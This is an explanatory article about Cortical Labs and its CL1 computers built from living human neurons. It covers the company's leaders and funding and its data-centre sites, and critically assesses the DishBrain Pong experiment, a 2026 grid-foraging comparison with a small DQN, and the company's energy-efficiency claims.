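# Cortical Labs: its leaders, its computers made with living neurons, and the ethics of synthetic biological intelligence

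## What is Cortical Labs, who leads it, and what does it sell?

Cortical Labs is a biotechnology company in Melbourne, Australia, that grows human neurons on electrode chips and sells access to them as computers. Its main product, the CL1, is a box containing one such chip, a life-support system for the cells, and an ordinary computer that sends the cells electrical pulses and reads their firing. The company became widely known in 2022, when its scientists reported that neurons in a dish had learned to play a version of the video game Pong. It calls what it is trying to build *synthetic biological intelligence* (SBI), meaning goal-directed behaviour produced by living neurons linked to a computer. Researchers still argue over how much such neurons learn, whether they can outperform silicon chips at any useful task, and whether a dish of human neurons could feel anything.

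### From a blood sample to a closed loop

Biologists make the neurons from a donor's blood or skin cells, which they first reset into *induced pluripotent stem cells* that can grow into other cell types. According to Refractor's *World's first "Synthetic Biological Intelligence" runs on living human cells*, Brett Kagan, the company's chief scientific officer, described to visiting journalists two ways of turning these stem cells into neurons. One is to bathe them in small molecules that imitate the chemistry of a developing foetal brain. This produces a mixture of cell types, which is closer to a real brain, but the scientists can't be sure exactly what they have grown. The other is to switch on particular neuron genes directly. This is quick and produces a nearly pure batch, but the result is less like a real brain, which contains many kinds of cell.

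In *Embodied Neurocomputation*, scientists at Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute Europe describe in detail how they grew two kinds of neurons (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026). One kind resembles those of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and the other those of the hippocampus, a region important for memory. They froze the young cells and thawed them when needed. For mixed cultures, they put 100,000 of each kind onto a chip in a five-microlitre drop, then waited 60 days for the cells to mature. During that time, the neurons grew branches and connected to one another in a pattern nobody designed.

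The chip is a *multielectrode array*, a small plate of electrodes that can both stimulate neurons and record from them. The electrodes can pass a tiny current into nearby cells, which makes some of them fire, and can detect the brief voltage changes ("spikes") that neurons produce when they fire by themselves. The CL1's array has about 60 usable electrodes for 200,000 neurons, or more than 3,000 cells per electrode, so the computer mostly stimulates groups of cells and counts the spikes that follow.

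A set-up is a *closed loop* when the neurons' firing changes the stimulation they receive next. One example is an experiment from the Dresden University of Technology, whose team were outside users working over the internet. In *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks*, Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues (2026) showed a CL1 culture handwritten zeros and ones. They shrank each picture to a grid of 16 squares and gave each square its own electrode. In their most successful version, the brightness of a square set the spacing of a short train of pulses. Turning the picture into pulses is called *encoding*. The culture fired in response, and software turned the spikes into a guess of "zero" or "one", which is called *decoding*. Before the next picture, the culture received a tenth of a second of rapid, regular pulses if the guess was right,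 or four seconds of slow ones if it was wrong.

Those two signals were chosen based on the free energy principle, a theory under which neurons should settle into activity that brings predictable input and move away from activity that doesn't. Schottlender and colleagues trained their decoding software beforehand and froze it once feedback began, so any later improvement had to come from the cells. People still made most of the decisions, including which electrodes and pulse patterns to use and how to read an answer from the spikes. The culture had no access to the idea of a digit.

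The CL1 cultures in the company's own 2026 paper are single flat sheets of cells on a plate, unlike an *organoid*, which is a three-dimensional cluster of cells grown from stem cells that resembles part of an organ, in this case part of a brain. A whole human brain has some 86 billion neurons in a highly ordered structure, receives input from the senses and controls muscles. A survey led by Schottlender, *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2026), lists both two- and three-dimensional cultures for the CL1, but in either case technicians separate the cells before plating them, which destroys any architecture they had. FinalSpark, which runs a competing remote platform, uses small three-dimensional balls of cells.

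The press material doesn't clearly distinguish organoids from neural cultures. Cortical Labs described its Melbourne site as built around "brain-like biological networks (organoids)", as quoted in Capital Brief's *Cortical Labs launches first human brain cell data centre*, and its partners in Singapore also use the word "organoids". "Neural culture" is the better term for the machines the company's scientists write about.

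### The company and its leaders

Hon Weng Chong and Andy Kitchen founded Cortical Labs in June 2019, after about a year of looking into hybrids of neurons and computers. Chong, a former medical doctor, had already started a health technology company, as Kahn reported in *A startup is building computer chips using human neurons* (2020). Kitchen was the first chief technology officer. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do almost any task as well as a person, and Chong argued that "the only true AGI we know of is biological intelligence". They were inspired by Takuya Isomura, a researcher at Japan's RIKEN institute, who had shown in 2015 that neurons on an electrode grid could learn to pick one signal out of a mixture.

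The Australian venture capital firm Blackbird invested about $610,000 of seed money in Cortical Labs. At that stage the company was trying to get mouse neurons to play Pong on a chip with 22,000 electrodes, and Chong told Kahn he expected to succeed by the end of 2020. The company says it succeeded in 2021, and the paper came out in 2022.

Later funding is less certain. Capital Brief's *Cortical Labs' push to commercialise biological computing* put the total at $10 million when the CL1 went on sale in 2025. Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026), a weaker source, estimates it in the low tens of millions and lists Horizons Ventures, LifeX Ventures, Radar Ventures and In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture arm, as backers alongside Blackbird. Kagan has complained that investors keep telling him the company doesn't "fit into a box" because it is neither quite AI nor quite medicine.

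Cortical Labs lists four executives on its staff page. Chong, who has a medical degree, is founder and chief executive. Kagan, who has a PhD, is chief scientific officer. His published work is in neuroscience and includes papers on the ethics of neural cultures. David Hogan holds Kitchen's old post of chief technology officer, and Andrew Doherty is chief hardware officer. Kitchen is no longer listed.

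Press reports often call Kagan a founder, which seems to be a loose use of the word. Blackbird's *Cortical Labs*, the investor's profile of the company, includes him in a "founding team" of five, along with Doherty and the designer Laura Summers, but gives the title "Founder" only to Chong and Kitchen. Kahn's 2020 report lists the same two cofounders. Kagan is probably called a founder because he was there early and has led the science.

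Chong is most likely still chief executive, although one recent source gives that title to Brett Kagan. Thompson's *Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI* (2026), a news story from 27 October about a new system that links 15 CL1s, has the search keyword "Cortical Labs CEO Brett Kagan" in its code. NUS Medicine (2026), the medical school of the National University of Singapore, quoted Chong as "Founder and CEO" in a joint announcement on 17 August, ten weeks earlier. The company could have changed chief executives in between, but a keyword is poor evidence of that and is most likely a mistake.

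### The CL1 and the Cortical Cloud

Cortical Labs launched the CL1 in Barcelona on 2 March 2025. Its chip is much simpler than the company's original one. Kagan described it to Refractor as "basically just metal and glass", with 59 electrodes in place of the many thousands on the old chip. The old chip gave far more detailed readings, but it was opaque, so nobody could look at the cells through it. Electrical charge also built up around the electrodes and harmed them. The new chip lets the machine draw out as much current as it puts in. The company advertises "our custom chips", but Zhou and colleagues list 60-electrode arrays from an outside supplier, Multi Channel Systems.

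A life-support system surrounds the chip, with pumps that circulate nutrient fluid, a waste filter, a gas mixer and a heater. The company says this keeps neurons alive for up to six months, after which the owner needs a fresh culture. The system sometimes needs more manual work than the advertising suggests. In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, 17 of the 26 cultures were kept in CL1s used only as small incubators, and staff changed their fluid by hand every day. The built-in pump changed the fluid for the other nine.

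The third part is the on-board computer, which runs the company's Biological Intelligence Operating System, or biOS. According to Cortical Labs' *Introducing the CL1*, the software runs a simulated world, turns events in that world into pulses, and lets the neurons' firing change what happens next. The box has a touchscreen and USB ports and needs no external computer.

Customers write their experiments in the programming language Python. Python programs are normally too slow and erratic for this work, because connections between neurons strengthen or weaken according to differences of a few milliseconds in when the cells fire. Hogan, Doherty and colleagues (2026), in *CL API*, put the delay in earlier Python-only systems at more than 60 milliseconds. In their system, the user specifies which electrodes should pulse, how strongly and in what order, and dedicated hardware controls the timing.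 A pulse can then begin about a tenth of a millisecond after the request.

The company sells a "code deployable biological computer", but the code runs on the conventional electronics, not in the neurons. The neurons receive pulses and fire, and the same pulses may produce a different response the next day. Hogan and colleagues list "deterministic biological responses" among the things the software does not guarantee.

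A CL1 costs about $35,000. HotHardware's *Cortical Labs Ships $35K Bio-Computer With Human Brain Cells For AI Research* gives a price of $20,000 each for a rack of 30, and adds that the company reportedly wants buyers to obtain ethical approval first. Buyers also need a laboratory that can handle cell cultures. Others can rent a unit for $300 a week through the Cortical Cloud, which the company markets as "Wetware-as-a-Service". They work from a web browser while staff in Melbourne look after the cells. The price of one CL1 would pay for more than two years of rental, and an owner would have to replace the neurons at least four times in that period.

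The likely customers are research groups. Chong talks about robotics, cybersecurity and fraud detection, but the use Kagan described to Refractor in most detail was drug testing, where human neurons might replace laboratory animals. Cultures are in limited supply. Schottlender and colleagues ran all their reported sessions on a single culture, about three hours at a time with three hours of rest in between, and attributed the uneven number of sessions to the scarcity of cultures.

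### Melbourne and Singapore

Most of the rentable machines are in Melbourne, at a site the company has called a biological data centre since March 2026. The company says the site is fully operational with 120 CL1s, IT Brief Australia reported, which matches the plan from the 2025 launch for four racks of 30. Zhou and colleagues recorded power use from 67 units in the cloud service over two days, which is direct evidence that much of the fleet has run at once. The name "data centre" overstates what the site is, since Kagan himself justified having 120 units by saying they allow well-controlled experiments, with enough cultures to find out why one learns and another doesn't.

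The Singapore installation is smaller, with a single rack of 20 CL1s at NUS Medicine's Life Sciences Institute. The neuroscientist Rickie Patani supervises the cell culture there, and the partners showed the system to about 80 guests on 6 August 2026. DayOne, a Singapore-based data centre operator, supplies capital and infrastructure. It plans to move the system into one of its commercial buildings after the university trial, and says it may expand to 1,000 units, subject to technical validation and regulatory approval.

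Published figures for the number of neurons in the Singapore rack differ by a factor of four. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) gives 16 million, or 800,000 in each of 20 units. Nexithon Technologies and Tom's Hardware's *Human brain cells set to power two new data centers* both give about 200,000 per unit, which makes 4 million for the rack. Of the partners' announcements, neither DayOne's nor the one NUS Medicine issued in August includes a neuron count.

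The lower figure has better support. Zhou and colleagues, who include Kagan and others from the company, report seeding 200,000 neurons per chip in their mixed cultures and adding a drug after a week to stop any remaining cells from dividing. Such a culture has little chance of growing to 800,000. Schottlender and colleagues, in a technical source, do put a CL1 culture at roughly 800,000 neurons, but they worked remotely and don't describe a count. That figure is also the one usually given for the 2022 Pong experiment, which used different hardware, and it may have carried over from there.

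The conflict remains unresolved because none of this is a count of the cells in Singapore, where Patani's group could be seeding more densely than Melbourne does. About 4 million is the better guess. That total covers 20 separate cultures, each on its own chip in its own box, so the largest network of connected neurons in the rack is limited to what fits on one chip.

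## What did the DishBrain experiment show?

The 2022 Pong result came from *DishBrain*, which Cortical Labs' scientists built before the CL1. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, reported that flat cultures of human and mouse neurons got better at a one-player version of Pong within about five minutes, while the controls did not. By "sentience" they meant responsiveness to sensory impressions. The improvement is probably real, but it is much smaller than "learned to play Pong" suggests, and the experiment does not show why the cells improved.

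### One rally

The team put roughly a million cells on a chip with about 26,000 electrodes. The software could read 1,024 electrodes at once and used eight to stimulate the cells. In the game, a ball bounces around a box at a fixed speed and a paddle guards one wall.

A rally begins when the software sends the ball in a random direction. The software stimulates the neurons through different electrodes depending on how far the ball is above or below the paddle. The pulses become more frequent as the ball gets closer, from 4 a second (4 Hz) at the far wall to 40 Hz at the paddle's wall.

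Every 10 milliseconds, the software counts the spikes in two "motor regions" elsewhere on the chip. More firing in one region moves the paddle up, and more in the other moves it down. Few cultures fire equally in both regions, and an imbalance would hold the paddle against an edge, so the software scales each region's activity towards a common level. It does no other decoding and has no trained weights, so the software itself could not learn the game.

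If the paddle hits the ball, all eight electrodes pulse together at 100 Hz for a tenth of a second and play continues. If it misses, the culture gets four seconds of pulses at 5 Hz and double the voltage, from random electrodes at random moments. Stimulation then stops for four seconds before the next serve.

An average culture played about 69 rallies in a 20-minute session, according to *Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency* (2024), a later analysis by Kagan and others who worked for the company. Each miss was followed by eight seconds of feedback and waiting, which added up to nearly half of each session.

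### Why random pulses might teach anything

The team could not reward a dish of neurons with a treat, so it based a substitute on the free energy principle, which was developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, the paper's last author. According to the principle, any system that keeps itself separate from its surroundings, such as a cell or a brain, has an implicit model of what it is likely to sense. If the model gives some input *o* the probability p(*o*), the *surprise* of that input is −ln p(*o*), which is large when the input is unlikely.

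The theory holds that these systems reduce *variational free energy*, which equals surprise plus a term for how wrong the system's "beliefs" are about the causes of its input. That term is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprise, and reducing it limits how large surprise can be. "Belief" is a technical term here, and in a culture it would be a pattern of connections that reflects regularities in the input.

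A system can reduce free energy by changing its beliefs to fit what it senses, or by acting so that what it senses fits its beliefs. The random pulses after a miss have no pattern, so no change of belief can make them predictable. The culture can only avoid them by hitting the ball. A hit also brings the same short burst every time and keeps the ball on a regular path. The culture should therefore drift towards firing patterns that make the paddle hit the ball.

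This is a bold prediction, because neither signal is obviously good or bad for a neuron. But it gives only the direction of the change, not how much a culture should improve or which synapses should produce the improvement.

### The main test

The main test covered 399 sessions. Live cultures played the game in 239 of them, 101 with 9 mouse cultures and 138 with 11 human ones. The other 160 were controls. In 80 of these, the chip held nutrient fluid but no cells. In 42, live cultures moved the paddle but received no information about the ball. In the other 38, random noise from a computer moved the paddle. Kagan and colleagues compared the average rally length (hits before a miss) in the first five minutes with that in the remaining fifteen.

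Only the live neuron cultures playing the game improved. In the later period, both the human and the mouse cultures had longer rallies than every control group. Electrically inactive kidney cells, tested separately, didn't improve.

The rally lengths are modest. *Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency* reports the averages below, which cover somewhat more sessions than the 2022 test. The journal version of that analysis, *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025), reports 174 sessions with human cells and 110 with mouse cells.

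| | Human, minutes 0–5 | Human, minutes 6–20 | Mouse, minutes 0–5 | Mouse, minutes 6–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits per rally | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Rallies with no hit | 54.4% | 49.3% | 53.3% | 50.2% |
| Rallies with three or more hits | 4.5% | 10.4% | 7.3% | 12.0% |

Each rally ends with one miss, so 0.65 hits per rally means the human cultures returned about 39% of the balls that came to their side. Later they returned about 46%, which amounts to roughly ten more hits over the last fifteen minutes than at their original rate. They still missed about half of all serves.

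At the start of the 2022 test, the human cultures had significantly shorter rallies than the mouse cultures, the cell-free chips and the random-noise paddle. Kagan and colleagues suggest that the cells at first controlled the paddle badly, or perhaps were "exploring". Part of the later gain only brought them up to the level of the cell-free chips. Human rally length rose by 31% in the table, but the same final length would have been a rise of only 19% from the mouse cultures' starting point. The comparison with the controls in the later period is therefore better evidence than the size of the rise.

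Results on other measures were more mixed. In the later period, the mouse cultures did not miss significantly fewer serves than the cell-free chips. According to the main text, the human cultures had significantly more long rallies than the random-noise paddle, but not significantly more than the other two control groups.

The team also found that human cells had a slight advantage over mouse cells, and presented this as preliminary evidence that human neurons process information better. The final scores of 0.854 and 0.852 hits per rally for the two groups don't support this. The cultures also differed in more than species. The mouse cells came straight from embryos and were ready after about 10 days, while the human cells were grown from stem cells and took about 80 days.

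### Taking the feedback away

If the theory is right, a culture should need feedback on its actions to learn, as well as information about the ball's position. A second experiment, with 486 sessions over three days of testing, compared three kinds of feedback. In the *stimulus* condition, hits and misses brought the usual pulses. In the *silent* condition, an equally long silence replaced the random pulses after a miss, and hits brought no special signal. In the *no-feedback* condition, the ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle and kept moving, while the electrodes still signalled its position.

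Only the stimulus cultures improved during a session, compared with their own performance at rest. By the later period they had the longest rallies, followed by the silent cultures and then the no-feedback cultures. Information about the ball was therefore not enough to produce improvement. Kagan and colleagues explain the silent group's middle position by noting that a miss still led to an unpredictable event, since the next serve went in a random direction.

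This is the paper's best evidence that feedback matters, but the three conditions differ in how much stimulation the cells receive, as well as in whether it depends on their play. A sharper test would give a second culture the same pulses at the same times, regardless of its own hits and misses. If that culture improved too, the stimulation itself would explain the improvement, whether or not it depended on the cells' play. The team acknowledged that the stimulation differed between conditions and listed testing stimulation decoupled from the game as future work.

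Extra paddle movement doesn't explain the result. The random-noise control moved its paddle the most but performed no better than the other controls, and paddle movement did not correlate with rally length.

The researchers also looked for signs of surprise in the cultures. They divided the chip into 18 clusters of electrodes and calculated the *information entropy* of the firing in each, which measures how uncertain it is whether a spike will occur in a given tenth of a second. If p is the probability of a spike, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is zero when a spike is certain to occur or certain not to, and highest when p is one half. As the researchers expected, entropy fell during play and jumped after random feedback. The jump remained after they adjusted for the number of spikes.

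In the silent condition, the silence after a miss raised the adjusted entropy even more than random pulses did, yet the cultures didn't improve over the session. If cultures learned simply to avoid high internal entropy, they should have learned at least as well from silence as from random pulses. Kagan and colleagues reply that entropy inside the culture need not match the unpredictability of its input, and that minimising entropy may be too simple an account of adaptive behaviour. They call the findings supportive but "not conclusive", which seems right.

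### Many sessions, few cultures

The 239 sessions of live play came from only 20 cultures, or about 12 each. Sessions with the same culture are not independent, because a culture that happens to have good connections between its sensory and motor areas will tend to do well repeatedly. Each repeat session therefore adds less evidence than a session with a new culture would.

The reported statistics don't seem to allow for this. Kagan and colleagues describe t-tests and analyses of variance, but no model that groups sessions by culture. For the improvement in human cultures, they report a t value of 10.44 and a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹. A p-value that small is consistent with treating the 138 sessions as independent. If the test treated the 11 cultures as the independent samples instead, the same t value would give a p-value of about one in a million. That would still be strong evidence,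 but counting each culture only once could also change the t value. The team made its data public, so somebody could run this analysis.

The researchers did not randomise the experiments or blind themselves to the conditions while running them, because they said experimenter bias could not influence the work. They did hide the conditions where possible before the final analysis. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2021) declared in the preprint that the two lead authors worked for Cortical Labs and had an interest in related patents. These facts make an independent replication more valuable, though they do not make the result wrong.

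The chips without cells helped the team find a flaw during the pilot studies. The software has to ignore its own pulses, or it will count them as neural firing and the stimulation will move the paddle directly. The team suspected that its first method for ignoring the pulses was failing, partly because of how the cell-free chips behaved, and further checks confirmed this. The team replaced it with a method that ignored all motor readings whenever the system sent a pulse. Any pulses still miscounted in the main test should have helped the cell-free chips too.

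The averages also hide a good deal of variation between cultures. Cultures with very uneven firing across the two motor regions did no better than controls. *Graph-based representation learning of neuronal dynamics and behavior* later reanalyzed recordings from 24 DishBrain cultures to look for what separates successful from unsuccessful learning.

Cultures improved within a session, but the researchers found no robust improvement from one day to the next, and wrote that cultures "appeared to relearn associations with each new session". They attribute this to the cells, since the cortex is not specialised for long-term memory. This is a serious limit for a computer, because its owner would want the training to last. It also means the improvement could be a short-lived adjustment to stimulation rather than a stored skill.

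### Simpler explanations

Neuroscientists have long known that stimulation changes the connections between neurons, and Kagan and colleagues offer an explanation based on these changes. The rapid, regular burst after a hit could strengthen the connections that were active just before it, because high firing rates promote strengthening. The random pulses after a miss could disrupt connections. Over many repetitions, firing patterns that lead to hits would outlast the others.

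The researchers see this as how the free energy principle might work in cells, so the two accounts are compatible. But that makes the experiment a weak test of the principle, because anyone who accepts ordinary synaptic plasticity could expect the same result from the same pulses without invoking surprise.

Khajehnejad and colleagues looked for the changes in the network directly and found that correlations between recording sites grew from the first two minutes of play to the last two, but not at rest. This fits with learning, but cultures at rest received no stimulation, so the comparison can't separate learning from a response to 20 minutes of stimulation. The researchers also couldn't see the physical connections because the chips were opaque.

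An experiment at the University of Reading goes further and removes the neurons. Strong, Holderbaum and Hayashi (2024), in *Electro-active polymer hydrogels exhibit emergent memory*, connected a lump of water-rich polymer gel to Pong. Electric fields marked the ball's position, and charged particles in the gel moved towards them. These particles spread out again slowly, so the gel kept a trace of where the ball had been. The software measured the current at three places and put the paddle where it estimated the current to be highest. Over 21 runs, average rally length rose from 4.3 to 5.1 hits. When the researchers scrambled or cut the link between gel and game, the improvement disappeared. (The gel's scores are higher than the neurons' because the game and the paddle control were different, so the two sets can't be compared.)

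The gel had no reward, punishment or synapses. Its results show that improving at Pong in a closed loop, but not when the loop is broken, isn't by itself evidence of anything brain-like. But the explanation for the gel's improvement doesn't fully account for DishBrain's. The gel improved just from receiving the ball's position. The no-feedback cultures also received it but did not improve, so something about the feedback mattered for the neurons' improvement that wasn't necessary for the gel's.

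### Is it playing Pong?

In *Brain Cells Playing Pong* (2022), the neurologist Steven Novella accepts that the network learned, in the sense that its responses shifted towards the desired ones, but he calls Pong "essentially just a metaphor" for this. The neurons received pulses at certain places and rates, and predictable stimulation reinforced firing that happened to go in the right direction. A programmer could have displayed the same inputs and outputs as a game of Pong or in hundreds of other ways. Novella says the networks performed "better than chance, but otherwise not very well".

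The controls address part of this. Cultures didn't improve when they were left at rest or when they received signals about the ball's position without feedback, so neither spontaneous firing nor those signals alone was enough. With feedback, the cultures' firing came to depend on the ball's position in a way that returned slightly more balls, so the game was more than a picture laid over random activity. But no control could show that the cells had any understanding of a game, and Novella is right that a different picture on the screen would have changed nothing for them. The cultures controlled a paddle a little better than chance and improved with feedback. "Played Pong" is fair shorthand for that, as long as nobody takes it to mean that they played well.

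Novella wrongly credits the team as the first to close the loop between stimulation and response in a dish. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* (Yaron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to the "animat in a petri dish" of Steve Potter's group, in which a culture controlled a simulated animal and received stimulation based on what the animal sensed. Other cultures later controlled simulated aircraft and robots. Kagan and colleagues also claim too much when they describe their work as the first to establish goal-directed learning of this kind in vitro. Their reference list includes a 2008 paper by Bakkum, Chao and Potter on an "embodied cortical network in a goal-directed learning task".

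DishBrain's contribution was mainly its design. Earlier researchers, including Bakkum, had chosen motor regions to suit each culture's existing activity, whereas the DishBrain team fixed one layout in advance and left the cells to adapt to it. The training was also simpler. In *Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior*, Chao, Bakkum and Potter (2008) steered a simulated network with an adaptive training algorithm and found that success depended on selecting the right stimuli. DishBrain used one fixed rule throughout, with predictable pulses for a hit and random ones for a miss. It also used human neurons as well as mouse ones, on a much denser chip, with a delay of about 5 milliseconds between a spike and the resulting stimulation.

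## Do living neurons outperform conventional AI?

No published result shows living neurons outperforming a leading AI system at any task. Cultures from Cortical Labs have beaten small learning programs at simple games when both had very little practice. In the only study that let the program keep practising, it caught up.

### The company's case

Chong starts from the fact that the only known general intelligence is biological. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so growing neurons might be a more energy-efficient route to AI than imitating them in silicon. Cortical Labs expresses this idea on its website with the slogan "Artificial Actual Intelligence", apparently with the first word struck through. The company also claims that its neural systems need "minimal energy and training data to master complex tasks".

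The 2022 Pong paper went further and suggested that a general form of SBI might arrive before artificial general intelligence, because biological systems are efficient and evolution has already shaped them. In November 2026, the evaluator METR reported that public silicon models could complete software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours about half the time. By comparison, Cortical Labs' cultures were looking for food on a 36-square grid.

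The University of Melbourne's *Brett Kagan features in The Age on the future of human computing* quotes Kagan as saying in an interview, "We're building a new kind of intelligence." He was more careful in Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*, where he called biological computing "a new tool in the intelligence toolbox". He also said that a pocket calculator will always beat him at long division, but that the best reinforcement-learning program still can't walk into a stranger's house and make a cup of tea. That compares AI with a person who has years of experience in kitchens, so it is weak evidence about a dish of neurons. Bloomberg's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) described the technology as "years or decades away" from challenging mainstream chips.

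### Finding food on a grid

Zhou and colleagues published the strongest test so far in May 2026 and revised it in October. In the test, a simulated animal searches a walled six-by-six grid for food. At each step it can go forward, turn left or turn right. Its only sense is a crude smell sensor that reads −1 if the smell is strongest to the left, 0 if it is strongest straight ahead, and +1 if it is strongest to the right or behind.

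The software converts the reading *x* into a pulse rate, F = F_min + (F_max − F_min)(*x* + 1)/2. With a range of 4 to 40 Hz, "left" becomes 4 pulses a second, "ahead" 22 and "right or behind" 40. In the later experiments, a group of electrodes in the middle of the chip all pulsed together at this rate. Three other regions, at equal distances from the middle, represented the three actions, and the animal took the action whose region fired most relative to its resting level. The location of the pulses therefore carried no information about the right move. As in DishBrain, the cells received regular bursts after a step that brought the animal closer to food and random pulses after any other step. None of these rules changed during a run, so any improvement had to come from the cells.

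Nobody knew which pulses would work, so the team varied six properties of the stimulation, including its current and timing, which gave 1,296 combinations. They tested each combination for 30 steps on some of 16 cultures, then tested the best 64 on ten new cultures, with four repeats. Five of the new cultures played 150 steps without a break, and the other five played five 30-step episodes with two-minute rests in between. The team found 12 combinations that worked consistently, after about 4,000 hours of play across 26 cultures.

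The table shows how often the animal took the correct action in the five-episode version. Random choices would be right 33% of the time.

| Correct actions | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Episode 4 | Episode 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of settings | 39% | 33% | 36% | 39% | 53% |
| Top 10% of settings | 35% | 35% | 36% | 38% | 42% |
| Bottom 1% of settings | 21% | 19% | 20% | 18% | 16% |
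| Chip without cells | 7% | 10% | 9% | 9% | 9% |

With the best settings, the cultures did no better in the fourth episode than in the first, and the whole gain came in the fifth and last. The top 10% improved more smoothly, which makes a fluke in one episode less likely, but a sixth and seventh episode would have been very informative.

The chips without cells scored well below chance, so the electrodes and software can't do the task by themselves. The scores were presumably that low because the software had no spikes to count and kept choosing the same action.

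The team's other control is much weaker than it looks. They replayed the recordings from the best runs with the three actions assigned to the wrong regions, and reported that the learning disappeared, with the average falling from 32% to 29%. That fall was inevitable given the original result. At any step, one region fires most and one action is correct, and two of the six ways to assign three actions to three regions pair that region with that action. The average score over all six is always one third, whatever the cells do. If the true assignment scores *p*, the five wrong ones must average (2 − *p*)/5, which is 29% when *p* is 53%. The published averages follow this formula exactly in every episode, so they add no information to the original result.

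The results from the separate wrong assignments are more useful. When the team swapped left and right but kept "forward" in place, the score still rose from 33% to 41%. Zhou and colleagues explain that most of the learning was about when to go forward. The cultures showed much less sign of learning to tell left from right.

Selection can also inflate the scores. If someone tests 64 settings on noisy cells and reports the best 1%, some of those will be there by luck. The team reduced this problem by choosing the shortlist on one set of cultures and testing it on another, and they say that learning reappeared when they moved the best settings to different cultures. However, the top 1% in the table comes from the same runs used to rank the settings. A cleaner test would fix the 12 final settings, run them on new cultures and report every result.

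Like the DishBrain study, this experiment had no live cultures that received the same pulses regardless of how they played, so it can't show that the feedback caused the improvement.

### The silicon opponent

The cultures' opponent was a *deep Q-network* (DQN), a standard program that learns by trial and error. For each situation *s* and action *a*, it keeps an estimate Q(*s*, *a*) of the total reward to come. After every step it moves this estimate towards r + γ max Q(*s*′, *a*′), where r is the reward it just received, *s*′ is the new situation, the maximum is over the possible next actions *a*′, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

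With the same number of steps, the best cultures scored 1.18 times as much as the DQN in the single long run and 1.25 times as much over the five episodes. In some ways the comparison favoured the DQN. Zhou and colleagues tuned it over about 9,500 settings, far more than the cultures got, and compared the same top percentage on both sides. The DQN also received the exact size of each reward, while the cultures received only one of two kinds of feedback.

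But this DQN was tiny, with a single layer of eight hidden units and, if its only input was the smell reading, fewer than a hundred adjustable numbers. It also learned from each step only once, which was probably a bigger handicap than its size, since it had only three readings to tell apart. DQNs normally store their past steps and train on them repeatedly to get more out of limited experience. The team removed this feature to match the cultures, which can't replay their past on demand.

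A DQN is also an odd choice for a task this small. A table of nine numbers, one for each pair of reading and action, could store everything worth learning. Zhou and colleagues avoided such methods because they wanted a program with learning dynamics complex enough to compare with a neural network. That is reasonable for studying learning, but it means the DQN's score is not the best that conventional software could achieve in 150 steps. A programmer could write a three-line program that moves towards the smell without any training.

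The two sides may also have had unequal practice. The DQN began each trial untrained, whereas the cultures had already played many trials with other settings. The rests between trials lasted two minutes, the same as those between episodes, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that effects could have carried over from one trial to the next. The carry-over was probably small, because the top 10% of settings started at 35%, close to chance.

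The team then gave the DQN up to 1,000 episodes instead of five. Every version needed at least four times as many episodes as the cultures to equal their score, and the DQN's scores eventually levelled off at about 75% of the maximum. The cultures hadn't levelled off after five episodes, so nobody knows how high they would have scored with more.

### Fewer examples, more time

The cultures showed *sample efficiency*, meaning that they improved after fewer attempts. Khajehnejad and colleagues had earlier found the same with Pong in *Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency* and its 2025 journal version. They compared the DishBrain cultures with three kinds of reinforcement-learning program, including DQNs, and limited the programs to about as many rallies as a culture can play in 20 minutes.

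In the last 15 minutes, four versions of the DQN had three or more hits in 6.1% to 6.9% of rallies, compared with 10.4% for the human cultures and 12.0% for the mouse cultures. The DQNs had started at about 7%, so they hadn't improved. The cultures started learning sooner, but they beat programs that had barely begun to learn. The comparison doesn't establish which would play better after a day.

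Sample efficiency is valuable when attempts are expensive. A robot that breaks something each time it fails can't practise a million times. In a simulation, though, a computer can run many attempts easily, and needing fewer attempts doesn't necessarily mean learning faster. With the 12 best settings in the grid study, each step took a culture 6 or 12 seconds, including feedback, so five episodes took between 23 and 38 minutes, including rests. An ordinary laptop could run a network with eight hidden units through 20 episodes in seconds.

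The cultures also compare poorly on cost. At the Cortical Cloud's price of $300 a week, the 4,000 hours of play would cost about $7,000, if those are hours on single machines. Those hours were mostly spent finding out how to communicate with the cells, and later users can start from the settings that worked. But the cells die after some months and the next culture has to learn from the beginning, while anyone can copy a trained DQN for free.

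### Does a CL1 save energy?

Stan (2026) reports in *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* that the company tells customers a CL1 uses about 25 watts. Zhou and colleagues confirmed this in the cloud service, where they measured a median of 22.7 watts, with 99% of readings at or below 25.5. They compared this with the 579 to 641 watts used by a typical workstation with a graphics processor.

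A machine's efficiency depends on how much work it does with its power, so a low wattage alone doesn't make it efficient. Engineers usually rate chips by arithmetic operations per watt, but neurons don't do arithmetic in that sense, and nobody knows how to count what they do instead. Zhou and colleagues say that no fair comparison per computation exists yet, and they hope their framework will eventually allow one.

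On the grid task, the culture almost certainly used more energy than the DQN it beat. A CL1 running at 22.7 watts uses between 31,000 and 52,000 joules over the five episodes. A 600-watt workstation would use that much in one to one and a half minutes, which should be ample time for the small DQN to reach the same score, and the DQN doesn't need a workstation. The CL1 figure also excludes the 60 days in which staff kept the cells warm and fed while they matured.

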